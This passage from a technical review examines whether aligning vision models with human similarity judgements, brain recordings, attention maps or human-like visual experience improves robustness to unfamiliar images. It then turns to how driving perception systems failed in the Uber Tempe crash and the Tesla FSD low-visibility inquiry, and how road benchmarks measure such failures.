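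The teacher next processes ImageNet's training images, and a standard algorithm sorts the resulting vectors into clusters. Software then makes ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher labels each triplet with a probability for each of the three possible answers instead of choosing one. These soft labels record how obvious or ambiguous each triplet is.

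In the last step, other models (the students) learn to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Passing on one model's outputs to another in this way is called distillation. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p:

loss = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

Suppose the teacher assigns the pairs in the fox triplet probabilities of 0.2 for the fox and the starfish, 0.7 for the fox and the cat, and 0.1 for the starfish and the cat. The student from the earlier example assigns them 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The three terms of the loss, calculated from the unrounded probabilities, are −0.26, 1.01 and 0.00, so the loss is about 0.75. It would be zero if the student matched the teacher.

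The slope of this loss with respect to each similarity is q − p, which gives the direction of the correction. For the fox and the starfish, the slope is 0.74 − 0.20 = +0.54, so training lowers their similarity. For the fox and the cat, it is 0.16 − 0.70 = −0.54, so training raises theirs. The similarity between the starfish and the cat is already about right. Over millions of triplets, these corrections rearrange the student's whole representation.

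To keep training stable, the method divides a student's similarities by 100 before the softmax and penalises large changes from the student's starting weights. With this division, raw values of 200, 50 and 0 would give the probabilities in the example. The penalty is used for much the same reason that gLocal protects close neighbours.

Students trained on triplets drawn completely at random were consistently worse at learning new classes from one example than students trained on triplets drawn using the clusters. Drawing two images from one ImageNet class and one from another worked as well as using the clusters, but requires labels.

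### Agreement with people

THINGS tests mostly broad distinctions, so Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of human judgements called Levels, with answers from 473 people to three kinds of triplet. Broad triplets show three different categories, fine-grained triplets show three images of one category, and class-boundary triplets show two images of one class and one of another. Five people judged each triplet.

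The supplement also includes UnAligNet, a version of the training without human data. The teacher is the original SigLIP, without the matrix fitted to THINGS, and everything else is the same. The table shows how often two of the students agreed with people. ViT-B is a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet.

| Test | Student | Before | After UnAligNet | After AligNet | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
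| THINGS | ViT-B | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% | 66.7% |
| THINGS | DINOv2 | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% | 66.7% |
| Levels, broad | ViT-B | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% | 61.9% |
| Levels, broad | DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Levels, fine-grained | ViT-B | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% | 65.9% |
| Levels, fine-grained | DINOv2 | 57.7% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 65.9% |
| Levels, class boundary | ViT-B | 88.7% | 91.7% | 94.0% | 89.2% |
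| Levels, class boundary | DINOv2 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 93.5% | 89.2% |

The human data made a clear difference. Without it, ViT-B still got about half of its gain on THINGS from the teacher, but DINOv2 became less human-like. Adding the data made DINOv2 much more human-like. The improvement on fine-grained triplets is surprising because the THINGS answers contain almost no information about differences within a category.

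Some scores are above the human ceiling. For Levels, this ceiling is how often one person's answer matches the majority of the other people who saw the triplet. One person's answer includes slips and personal quirks, so a model that reliably gives the typical answer can exceed the ceiling without judging similarity better than people do.

The students also became unsure about the same triplets as people. Before training, a model's uncertainty about broad triplets was almost unrelated to how long people took to answer them (correlations from −0.01 to 0.18). Afterwards, the correlations were 0.48 to 0.51.

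### One-shot learning with and without the human data

To test whether the new representations were more useful, Muttenthaler and colleagues froze the students and trained linear probes on them with one labelled image per class. They tested four students on ten datasets, including birds, flowers, pets and scenes. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases, and at best made DINOv2 2.7 times as accurate on pet breeds. Larger students seemed to benefit more. With ten labelled images per class, the average gain was 2.4 percentage points for a small vision transformer, 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for a larger one.

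UnAligNet also produced most of this improvement, and Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that the gains come largely from the teacher and the distillation method. The human data still helped somewhat, as AligNet outperformed UnAligNet in 80 of 110 combinations of student and dataset, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

Human similarity judgements help a little with one-shot learning, while a good teacher helps a lot, as it did in the robot experiment by Kachaev and colleagues.

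### Accuracy on unfamiliar images

The supplement reports OOD robustness gains from AligNet but no corresponding results for UnAligNet. This gap is unfortunate because the OOD tests are the evidence for the claim that human alignment makes models more robust.

AligNet raised every student model's accuracy on all four versions of BREEDS, which tests new subclasses, and on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen for being hard. The gains on ImageNet-A averaged 5.6 percentage points and reached 9.5. Average gains were smaller on artificial corruptions (1.8 points on ImageNet-C) and on paintings and other renditions (1.4 points on ImageNet-R). Accuracy also rose by 1.5 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures with corrected labels, so some of the improvement probably comes from the models being better overall.

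BREEDS tests something close to what AligNet teaches. Its classes are broad groups of ImageNet classes, and AligNet's triplets teach a model to put images from the same broad cluster together. The triplets also come from ImageNet, so a student may well have seen a subclass such as Dalmatians during alignment even if the probe never did. A network trained from scratch on AligNet alone did about as well as the other students on two of the four BREEDS versions, but fell far short of them on ImageNet-A and the other ImageNet variants. The BREEDS results therefore show that the broad groups carry over to new subclasses, but they are weaker evidence about kinds of image that neither the student nor the probe has seen.

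A few students outperformed the teacher on one version of BREEDS, which Muttenthaler and colleagues see as some evidence that the human data helped. The large SigLIP model also improved when they used it as a student, and it can't have gained from a stronger teacher. This argument is reasonable, but the clusters and the choice of triplets could explain both results without any human judgements. Training the same students on UnAligNet and running BREEDS again would show whether the human judgements made a difference.

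The gains on ImageNet-A may also come from the teacher's training data. SigLIP learned from a huge collection of varied web images, and such variety is the best-supported cause of robustness in CLIP-type models. A student trained only on ImageNet might gain some of this robustness from any SigLIP teacher, human-aligned or not. The results for stronger students fit this explanation fairly well. SigLIP students got slightly worse on corruptions and renditions, and for the newer SigLIP 2 the effect on the ImageNet variants was negligible or even harmful. SigLIP students still improved on ImageNet-A, but their teacher was also a larger model.

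### Comparison with other robustness methods

The paper describes AligNet's improvements as comparable to those of leading methods designed for OOD robustness. The supplement compares AligNet with results from a survey by Liu and colleagues, all for vision transformers of the same size. In the table, "masked images" means training a model to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
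|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.7% | 61.6% | 11.3% | 32.8% |
| Adversarial training | 73.4% | 60.4% | 8.8% | 50.7% |
| Masked images | 83.6% | 73.1% | 37.4% | 49.8% |
| CLIP | 68.4% | 61.9% | 50.0% | 77.7% |
| Ordinary training, then AligNet | 77.6% | 65.4% | 15.2% | 40.2% |
| SigLIP, then AligNet | 82.8% | 73.3% | 37.0% | 81.4% |

The claim holds only for adversarial training, which is a weak standard because adversarially trained networks did so badly in the laboratory comparisons. An ordinary classifier with AligNet still misclassified about 85% of the photographs in ImageNet-A, far more than CLIP or the model trained on masked images did.

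SigLIP with AligNet scores much higher, mostly because SigLIP was already strong before AligNet was applied. It has the best ImageNet-R score in the table, 81.4%, even though AligNet slightly lowered the accuracy of SigLIP models on that test. On ImageNet-A it only matches the model trained on masked images, which learned without similarity judgements.

The supplement also lists ImageNet-C accuracies of 34.3% for ordinary training and 72.3% for the same type of model with AligNet. AligNet can't account for the full 38-point difference, since its own before-and-after comparison showed an average gain of 1.8 points. The survey and the AligNet paper presumably measured accuracy on the corruptions differently.

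Muttenthaler and colleagues expected the modest results on corruptions and renditions. They think AligNet gives models clearer concepts but doesn't help when the corruption or artistic style itself causes the error. They tested new subclasses, newly collected photographs, hard photographs, artificial corruptions and artistic renditions, but not a move to another hospital's scanners or another city's roads. The problem in such moves is often a change in how the images look, which is the kind of change AligNet helped with least.

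### What changes inside the models

In an ordinary ViT-B, the vectors for lizards lie near those for some plants and fruit with a similar colour, texture or background. After AligNet training, they lie near those for other animals. More generally, the training moves representations of the same kind of object closer together and those from different broad categories further apart, although it never used a list of categories.

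UnAligNet instead pushed ViT-B's representations of same-class images further apart, apparently because the model gave more weight to superficial differences, such as whether a photograph was in colour or black and white. To check this, Muttenthaler and colleagues picked the 200 pairs of same-class images on which the two versions' similarity scores differed most, and asked 49 people how similar their content was. The people's ratings correlated with AligNet's at 0.64 and with UnAligNet's at −0.12. Choosing the most extreme pairs exaggerates the contrast, but the result still suggests that the model learned from the human data to ignore some changes of style. Yet the average gain on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and sketches, was small, so a representation can look more sensible without being much more robust.

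The students' representations also became much more like one another, whatever their original training. Some of this convergence is unavoidable because they all learned from the same teacher. But Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, found that models trained separately already have much in common. They reduced each of 162 models to 50 dimensions, each a pattern of similarity among object images, and measured how often each dimension reappeared in other models. People could not interpret 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Models with more widely shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgements better.

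Other models may therefore provide some of what people's judgements add to a model. If so, training on what many models share could perhaps give part of AligNet's benefit without collecting any judgements. Mahner and colleagues did not try this, and model performance did not explain their measure of sharing, so it's far from certain that such training would improve robustness.

Human similarity judgements depend on context, but even a model that agrees closely with people on THINGS gives each image one fixed vector. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the dog looks like the odd one out because the other two are vehicles. If people see the three next to a picture of a deer, they pick the canoe because the other two pictures contain animals.

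Born and colleagues added a small network that uses the context picture to change how much each feature counts towards similarity. It improved agreement with people by up to 15% compared with a version that ignored context. Both AligNet and ordinary models benefited, so AligNet's training had not already supplied this ability. The team included several of AligNet's developers. The experiment measured only agreement with people, so it gives no direct evidence about robustness, but it exposes a weakness in using a fixed set of similarities as the target. The features that make two images alike for one purpose can be the wrong ones for another, and a classifier in an unfamiliar setting needs the features that matter for its own task.

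## Training models on brain data, human attention and human-like visual experience

Similarity judgements show which images people find alike, but reveal little about how people see them. Researchers have tried to make models see more as people do by building parts of the visual system into a network, or by training it on brain recordings or on the parts of images that people mark as important. They have also degraded training images to resemble what people see in everyday life.

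### A front end modelled on the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process most signals from the eyes. Its cells respond to simple features such as edges and bars. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) compared existing networks with recordings from primates. They found that networks with a layer that matched V1 better also resisted adversarial attacks better.

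To go beyond this correlation, they built a model of V1 into new networks, called VOneNets. Their first stage is a fixed set of filters for edges and bars, with added random noise like that in real cells. Training changes only the ordinary network that follows it.

The DiCarlo Lab, which developed VOneNets, reports that they outperformed their base networks by 18% and the best competing methods by 3%. However, the benchmark averages performance on adversarial attacks and common corruptions. Better resistance to attacks alone could raise that average this much, so the result is weak evidence of OOD robustness.

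Even the improvement in robustness to adversarial attacks is uncertain, because random noise makes an attack harder to compute, and Hoak and colleagues suspected that earlier tests had used weak attacks.

A follow-up, *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024), targets corruptions. It adds a simulation of visual processing before signals reach the cortex and reports better robustness.

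### Training on recordings from monkeys

Another approach is to train a network to match brain recordings. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, used electrodes to record from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of six macaques. IT is a late visual area whose activity predicts which objects a monkey will recognise. They then fine-tuned a network that could already classify ImageNet pictures. In simplified form, the loss was:

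total loss = classification loss + λ × mismatch with IT

The mismatch is low when pictures that cause similar activity in IT also have similar vectors in a late layer of the network. The constant λ sets the weight of the mismatch.

The resulting networks that more closely matched IT in animals left out of the training behaved more like people and were more resistant to adversarial attacks. Both improvements carried over to pictures with different visual statistics, but not to kinds of object missing from the recordings. Training on recordings of responses to elephants and faces would therefore probably not make a network more robust at recognising buses.

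It is also unclear how much training on IT data can improve a network's robustness to adversarial attacks. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) computed small image changes designed to disrupt the responses of recording sites in macaque IT. The sites did not appear to be more robust than the features of adversarially trained networks, which learn without any brain data.

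### Natural corruptions and shuffled recordings

Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, tested whether brain data helps with natural corruptions. They trained a small network on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, while also training it to match recordings from macaque V1, IT and V4, which lies between them. They tested it on 19 corruptions that they had not added to the training pictures.

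Any improvement might come from the pictures shown to the monkeys or from giving the network a second task, since a second task can keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Jain and colleagues therefore trained other networks on shuffled recordings, which pair each picture with the brain's response to a different one. Shuffling keeps the pictures and the overall statistics of brain activity but removes the connection between them.

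They measured the match between network and brain in three ways. DCCA finds combinations of network features and brain signals that are highly correlated. InfoNCE works much like CLIP's training, with brain responses in place of captions. VICReg brings the network's and the brain's vectors for the same picture closer together while keeping the vectors for different pictures varied. The table gives results for networks trained on all three brain areas, over ten runs.

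| Method | Corruptions with a significant gain over no brain data | Effect of shuffling the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| DCCA | None | Large losses on all 19 |
| InfoNCE | Contrast | None |
| VICReg | Contrast, saturation, fog, frost | Significant differences on 9 of 19 |

If the content of the recordings is responsible for a gain, a network trained on them should beat both an ordinary network and one trained on shuffled recordings. The network trained with VICReg did so for contrast, fog and frost. With DCCA, real recordings gave much better results than shuffled ones but no better than none, so the shuffled recordings probably just did harm. InfoNCE's gain on contrast can't be credited to the content of the recordings either, because shuffling them made no difference. The benefit was therefore limited to a few corruptions and one training method. The network was also only about 45% accurate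 on clean pictures, so the result may not apply to larger models.

Earlier work on V1 had given mixed results. Jain and colleagues report that V1 recordings improved accuracy in an experiment by Federer and colleagues (2020), but random data with similar statistics did about as well. Safarani and colleagues (2021) used monkey V1 data to make a network more robust to 9 of 14 corruptions, and more data brought larger gains. V1 responses change a lot when a picture moves slightly, which is one reason to expect later visual areas to be more useful.

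### Brain data and fine detail

Training on human brain data has improved robustness where training on shuffled data did not, but the improvement was in resistance to adversarial attacks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks*, studied networks trained to match activity in seven human visual areas. Networks matched to later areas resisted attacks better than those matched to V1. Networks trained on shuffled or random data did not show these gains.

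Shao and colleagues then asked whether brain data helps only by making networks rely less on fine detail, as blurring a model's input does. They broke down the image changes that fooled each network into patterns of different fineness, measured in cycles (the number of light-dark stripes that fit across the picture). Earlier research had found that people recognise objects mainly using a middle range, 28 to 56 cycles in these pictures. The more an attack had to concentrate on this range, the more robust the network was (correlation 0.98). Robustness also correlated with reliance on very coarse patterns, below 3.5 cycles (0.87).

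To test whether these preferences caused the robustness, they trained new networks without brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled everything outside a chosen range, so only that range remained useful. Training networks to rely on the middle range made them less robust, despite the 0.98 correlation. Training them to rely on coarse patterns helped slightly or not at all. So relying less on fine detail can't fully explain how brain data helps against attacks.

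Surveys of existing networks also provide little evidence that brain-like models handle natural distribution shifts better. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, accuracy on standard OOD benchmarks did not reliably predict how well a network matched activity in the primate visual cortex, although robustness to adversarial attacks did for naturalistic images.

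Even for adversarial attacks, the relation between robustness and similarity to the brain depends on the brain area and the measure. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency preference and predictivity* (2022), adversarially trained networks predicted macaque V1 responses better than ordinary networks. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares networks with the later areas V4 and IT, measuring how similarly the evidence for a decision varies across pictures. By this measure, nine adversarially trained networks were slightly less similar to the brain than ordinary networks. Their similarity to the brain averaged 0.27, compared with 0.69 between networks with similar adversarial training.

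### The neural harmonizer

Asking people to mark the important parts of a picture is much easier than recording from their brains. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used such marks on 196,499 ImageNet pictures, collected through the web game ClickMe. While a player marks a picture, a classifier tries to recognise the object from the marked parts alone. Averaging the marks across players gives a map of how important each part is.

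Their training method, the neural harmonizer, compares this map with one computed for the network, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. The loss is:

total loss = λ₁ × map mismatch + classification loss + λ₂ × sum of squared weights

The last term is standard and keeps the network's weights small. To calculate the mismatch, the method subtracts each map's average and divides by its standard deviation, which puts the two maps on the same scale. It then sets negative values to zero, so that only areas of above-average importance count.

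Suppose a picture of a hare has four equal regions: head, body, grass and sky. The human map gives them values of 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0, and the network's map gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0. After the adjustment, the human map is 1.63, 0, 0, 0 and the network's is 0, 0, 1.67, 0. The mismatch is the distance between them:

√(1.63² + 1.67²) ≈ 2.33

The mismatch depends only on the pattern of values, so it would be zero if the network's original values were exactly twice the human ones. The method repeats the comparison on smaller, blurrier copies of the maps to compare coarse patterns as well as exact positions. It leaves out the mismatch for training pictures without a human map.

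Fel and colleagues score alignment as the correlation between human and network maps, divided by the correlation between maps from two halves of the players (0.66). The harmonizer raised a vision transformer's score from 28.7% to 72.6%, so the raw correlation rose from about 0.19 to 0.48. The transformer's ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. Two older convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, improved similarly. EfficientNetB0 became much more aligned but hardly more accurate.

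These gains in accuracy might come partly from the rest of the training recipe. Fel and colleagues checked that the recipe without human maps reproduced the published accuracy of VGG16 and ResNet-50, but they describe no such check for the transformer, which improved the most.

Another control would be to train networks on maps that don't come from people, such as automatic outlines of the object, to test whether people's choices matter or ignoring the background is enough. A map that always favours the centre would also be a useful comparison. Only 42 of the 84 networks in the survey matched people's maps better than the average human map did when it was used unchanged for every picture.

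The harmonizer experiments did not test models on standard OOD sets such as ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R. The closest was an experiment in which 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture showed an animal, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible against a background of noise. As more pixels became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy improved in a more human-like way than the original's, although it had not been trained on this task. But the scores were normalised because people answering this quickly were never perfectly accurate, so the comparison measures similarity to people more than accuracy on altered pictures.

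### Are better models worse models of human vision?

Networks have become more accurate over the years without much human data, but less human-like on some measures. DenseNet121 had the highest alignment score of the 84 networks, at 38%. ConvNeXt, the most accurate, reached 85.8% on ImageNet but only 22% on alignment. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Serre and colleagues, 2023) found a similar decline in how well 135 networks predicted responses in inferotemporal cortex. Linsley and Serre argue that the mismatch with biological vision is widespread and growing.

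This trend may not hold for every measure of alignment. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 models under controlled conditions. As the models grew, their behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates, but their match to brain activity levelled off.

If more accurate networks really are less aligned with human importance maps, the case for alignment as a route to robustness would be weaker. More accurate networks usually do better on unfamiliar pictures too, so some would be gaining robustness while losing this kind of alignment. Fel and colleagues suggest that the trade-off may arise because networks have become better than people at ImageNet, or because they have learned more of its shortcuts. Many of those shortcuts probably still work on newly collected pictures.

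Bowers and colleagues blame the mismatch between networks and human vision on the networks' design. Linsley and Serre reply that the harmonizer made networks much more human-like without changing their design, and conclude that the main problem is the data and objectives used in training. The harmonizer results support this conclusion for importance maps, but not yet for OOD robustness.

Training data that more closely resembles human visual experience has been less successful so far. Linsley and Serre say that first-person video has brought little benefit, possibly because the datasets are too small. They suggest using computer-generated 3D scenes to produce as much binocular video as needed.

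### Training on blur and simulated development

Much of what people see is blurred, because their eyes focus at one distance at a time and resolve fine detail only near the centre of gaze. In *Ecological Vision Hypothesis* (2026), Jang and colleagues propose that people become robust by learning from such difficult viewing conditions. If so, networks trained under similar conditions should also become more robust and more human-like. Frequent blur during training would make texture a less reliable cue and shape more useful.

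In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur in convolutional neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained networks on a mix of clear and blurred images. Compared with networks trained only on clear images, these networks were more sensitive to shape, more robust to several kinds of visual noise, and better at predicting brain responses to objects.

Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, also based training on the order in which human vision develops. Young infants see little fine detail, need strong contrast and have poor colour vision. The researchers applied these limitations to the training images and gradually removed them, following measurements of human vision from infancy to adulthood. The resulting networks relied strongly on shape and were more robust to image corruptions and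 adversarial attacks.

Neither method needs new human labels. A blurred photograph of a bus is still labeled "bus", and the blur settings can come from existing measurements of eyesight. Software can then process any number of pictures, whereas ClickMe needed people to mark each one.

It is less clear how far the benefits extend beyond the degradations used in training. Jang and Tong's results with noise are encouraging because the networks had trained on blur. But an average over a standard benchmark can be misleading. In ImageNet-C, for example, four of the 15 corruptions are forms of blur and another is low contrast. If developmental training raised accuracy by 15 points on these five and had no effect on the other ten, the average would rise by 5 points. Evaluations should therefore report accuracy separately for the corruptions least like the training images.

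The benefit might also come from variety rather than from similarity to human vision. To test this, researchers could train another network on degradations that are equally varied but less human-like. For developmental training, they could also present the same degraded images in random order to test whether the infant-to-adult sequence matters. More reliance on shape would not settle the question, because blurring an ordinary model's input also makes it rely more on shape, while lowering its accuracy.

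If the ecological hypothesis is right, human-like training should help most with conditions that people often encounter, such as fog and twilight. There is less reason to expect it to help with conditions that are also new to people. Human performance on LAION-C's artificial distortions fits this prediction. Much like Linsley and Serre, Jang and colleagues expect further progress from training data that teaches networks about 3D scenes and shapes.

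### Between classifying and generating images

Changing what training rewards can also make a network more human-like without any data from people. An ordinary classifier learns P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the picture, while a generative model learns P(X), the probability of the picture itself. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained networks on a mixture of the two goals:

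objective = α × log P(X) + (1 − α) × log P(Y|X)

Training maximises this objective, with the first term rescaled so that both goals have a comparable influence. At α = 0 the network learns only to classify, and at α = 1 it learns only how probable pictures are. The team trained 11 networks with the same design and training data but different values of α. Earlier comparisons, such as those between Imagen and ordinary classifiers, used models that differed in training objective, design and training data all at once.

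One network can learn both goals because it can use its class scores in two ways. The softmax turns the scores into label probabilities, and the sum of their exponentials is proportional to the probability of the picture. Suppose the scores for "cat" and "dog" are 3 and 0 for one picture, and 1 and −2 for another. The softmax gives "cat" a probability of 95% for both pictures. But the exponentials add up to 21.1 for the first and 2.9 for the second, so the network assigns the first picture about seven times the probability of the second.

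Chang Ortega and colleagues compared the networks with people on six benchmarks, and an intermediate α was best on all of them. The best value was about 0.3 for matching human importance maps, about 0.8 for matching people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, and around 0.5 or 0.6 for the other four. On altered pictures, networks with an intermediate α had higher error consistency with people than those at either extreme, but lower than Imagen. The shape bias of these intermediate networks reached almost 0.7.

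The network at α = 1 never learned any labels, so its poor results on classification tasks are unsurprising. It is more useful to compare the intermediate settings with the ordinary classifier at α = 0. Nine of the 11 settings were intermediate, so if α made no difference, the best setting would be an intermediate one on all six benchmarks about 30% of the time (9/11 to the sixth power). Chance is a less likely explanation for the measures that changed steadily with α, as some did.

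The comparison shows that a network can become more human-like without training on human judgements, marks or brain recordings. But the best value of α depended on how human-likeness was measured, so no single value makes a network most human-like overall. The best value for OOD accuracy could be different again, and Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that human-likeness does not guarantee robustness.

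## How driving perception fails outside its training conditions

Most laboratory tests of robustness measure whether a model can name one object in one photograph. A self-driving car has to find many objects at once (perception), predict where each is heading (prediction) and choose a path (planning). An error at any of these stages can cause a crash, but better vision can only prevent perception errors and their consequences.

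### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's decisions from its logs and published its findings in 2019.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, switching between labels several times, but never as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributed this to the software's design, which did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

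Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore kept predicting that Herzberg would stay still or move along a lane, when she was walking into the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking by one second in case of a false alarm.

The changing labels were a perception error, the lost positions were a prediction error, and the delayed braking was a planning error. A wrong label might have done less harm if it had stayed the same. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

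The crash is weak evidence about vision models. The car used radar and laser sensors as well as cameras, and engineers had built in the assumption about crosswalks, so the failure did not come only from a gap in the training images.

### The reduced-visibility inquiry

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver stays ready to take over. On 17 October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The investigation covers about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

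NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, when it covered 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency was also examining six more crashes for a possible link, and it has to complete this stage before it can pursue a recall. On 2 July 2026 the agency asked Tesla for more information in a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that still describes the failure as "potential". The inquiry was ongoing in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

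NHTSA's engineering analysis focuses on whether Tesla's FSD detects degraded visibility and warns the driver in time, which is OOD detection rather than OOD robustness. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's finding that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor conditions or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla has since updated the detection system, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

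NHTSA also describes crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These perception failures have two possible explanations. The camera image may have shown the vehicle in a form the model couldn't recognise, in which case a more robust model might have helped. Or glare may have hidden the vehicle completely, in which case no model could have detected it from the image and the car needed another sensor, such as the radar that Tesla stopped using in 2021.

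We can't tell from nine crashes how often FSD fails in fog, because NHTSA has not published how far the cars drove in fog without crashing. Outsiders can check little of the evidence. Nearly all of the 55 documents on the first inquiry's public page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

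Other crashes reported in 2026 say even less about perception:

- In Fairfield, California, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway on 13 October and hit a parked patrol car. The driver said that he had been asleep with FSD on, but Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed this.
- In Texas, a Tesla hit a house and killed a woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, Tesla's older system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.
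- Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report three deaths in crashes where Tesla's systems were reportedly on, but redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about them.

### How the road benchmarks work

Unlike crash reports, benchmarks can measure how often a model fails. Many test semantic segmentation, where the model assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road, person or bus. The usual training set is Cityscapes, which has 2,975 training images taken by day in good weather.

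The standard score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class:

IoU = pixels that both the model and the label assign to the class ÷ pixels that either assigns to it

Suppose a bus covers 100 pixels, and the model marks 90 pixels as bus, 70 of them correctly. Then the IoU is 70 ÷ (100 + 90 − 70) ≈ 58%. The mIoU is the average IoU over all classes, 19 in most road tests, so a rare class such as bus counts as much as the road.

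ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, contains real photographs split equally between fog, night, rain and snow, each paired with a photograph of roughly the same place in normal conditions. For a model trained on Cityscapes, both the streets and the conditions are new, so a low score could be due to either or both.

Cityscapes-C avoids this problem by applying 16 artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to Cityscapes images. The streets and labels stay the same, but the fog is simulated.

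### Repainting the scene without moving the road

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, apply the same idea to driving decisions. They treat a driving scene S as a combination of its geometry G (the road and the objects on it) and its appearance A:

P(S) = P(A|G) × P(G)

The navdream benchmark changes the appearance of real driving scenes but leaves the road and vehicles where they were. An image generator repaints 2,304 scenes in ten styles, including heavy snow, dusk, dust, motion blur and the look of an old photograph. This gives 23,040 test cases, each with views from three cameras.

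Wang and colleagues tested three planners, which turn camera images into a path for the car. LTF predicts a path directly, DiffusionDrive refines a rough path step by step, and GTRS-Dense scores many candidate paths and picks the best. The driving score multiplies the results for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. It then multiplies that product by an average of the scores for less critical qualities such as progress and comfort, so a serious failure can reduce the score for a scene to zero.

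Each planner came in three versions. The first used its ordinary image network. The second kept that network but also trained on five of the repainted styles. The third replaced the network with a frozen DINOv3 and trained only the parts after it, without repainted images. The table shows scores on the original scenes and on the five styles that no version trained on.

| Planner | Ordinary | Also trained on five other styles | Frozen DINOv3 |
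|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 | 85.2 → 81.9 | 85.7 → 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 | 86.6 → 82.0 | 87.3 → 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 | 87.9 → 85.2 | 87.8 → 87.2 |

The ordinary planners lost between 5.8% and 10.1% of their score, and those with DINOv3 lost 1% or less. Training on other styles also reduced the loss, but not as much as DINOv3 did.

These losses reflect a mixture of dangerous and possibly sensible driving. LTF's score for staying on the drivable area fell from 92.4 to 87.5, which is clearly bad. One of the largest declines for GTRS-Dense was in its progress score, from 81.8 to 75.9. A careful driver would also slow down in heavy snow, but navdream uses the same recorded human path as its reference in every style, so extra caution earns no credit in the score.

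Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller DINOv3, either frozen or fine-tuned along with LTF, to separate the effect of freezing from that of choosing DINOv3. Both versions scored 86.4 on the original scenes. On the repainted scenes, the frozen version fell to 84.5 and the fine-tuned version to 79.9, a percentage drop not much smaller than the ordinary LTF planner's. Most of the benefit therefore depended on keeping DINOv3's features unchanged while LTF trained on the driving data.

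Freezing the features failed in the robot experiment by Kachaev and colleagues. Wang and colleagues may have avoided the same problem by training a small network to adapt the frozen features and a new planner that uses them.

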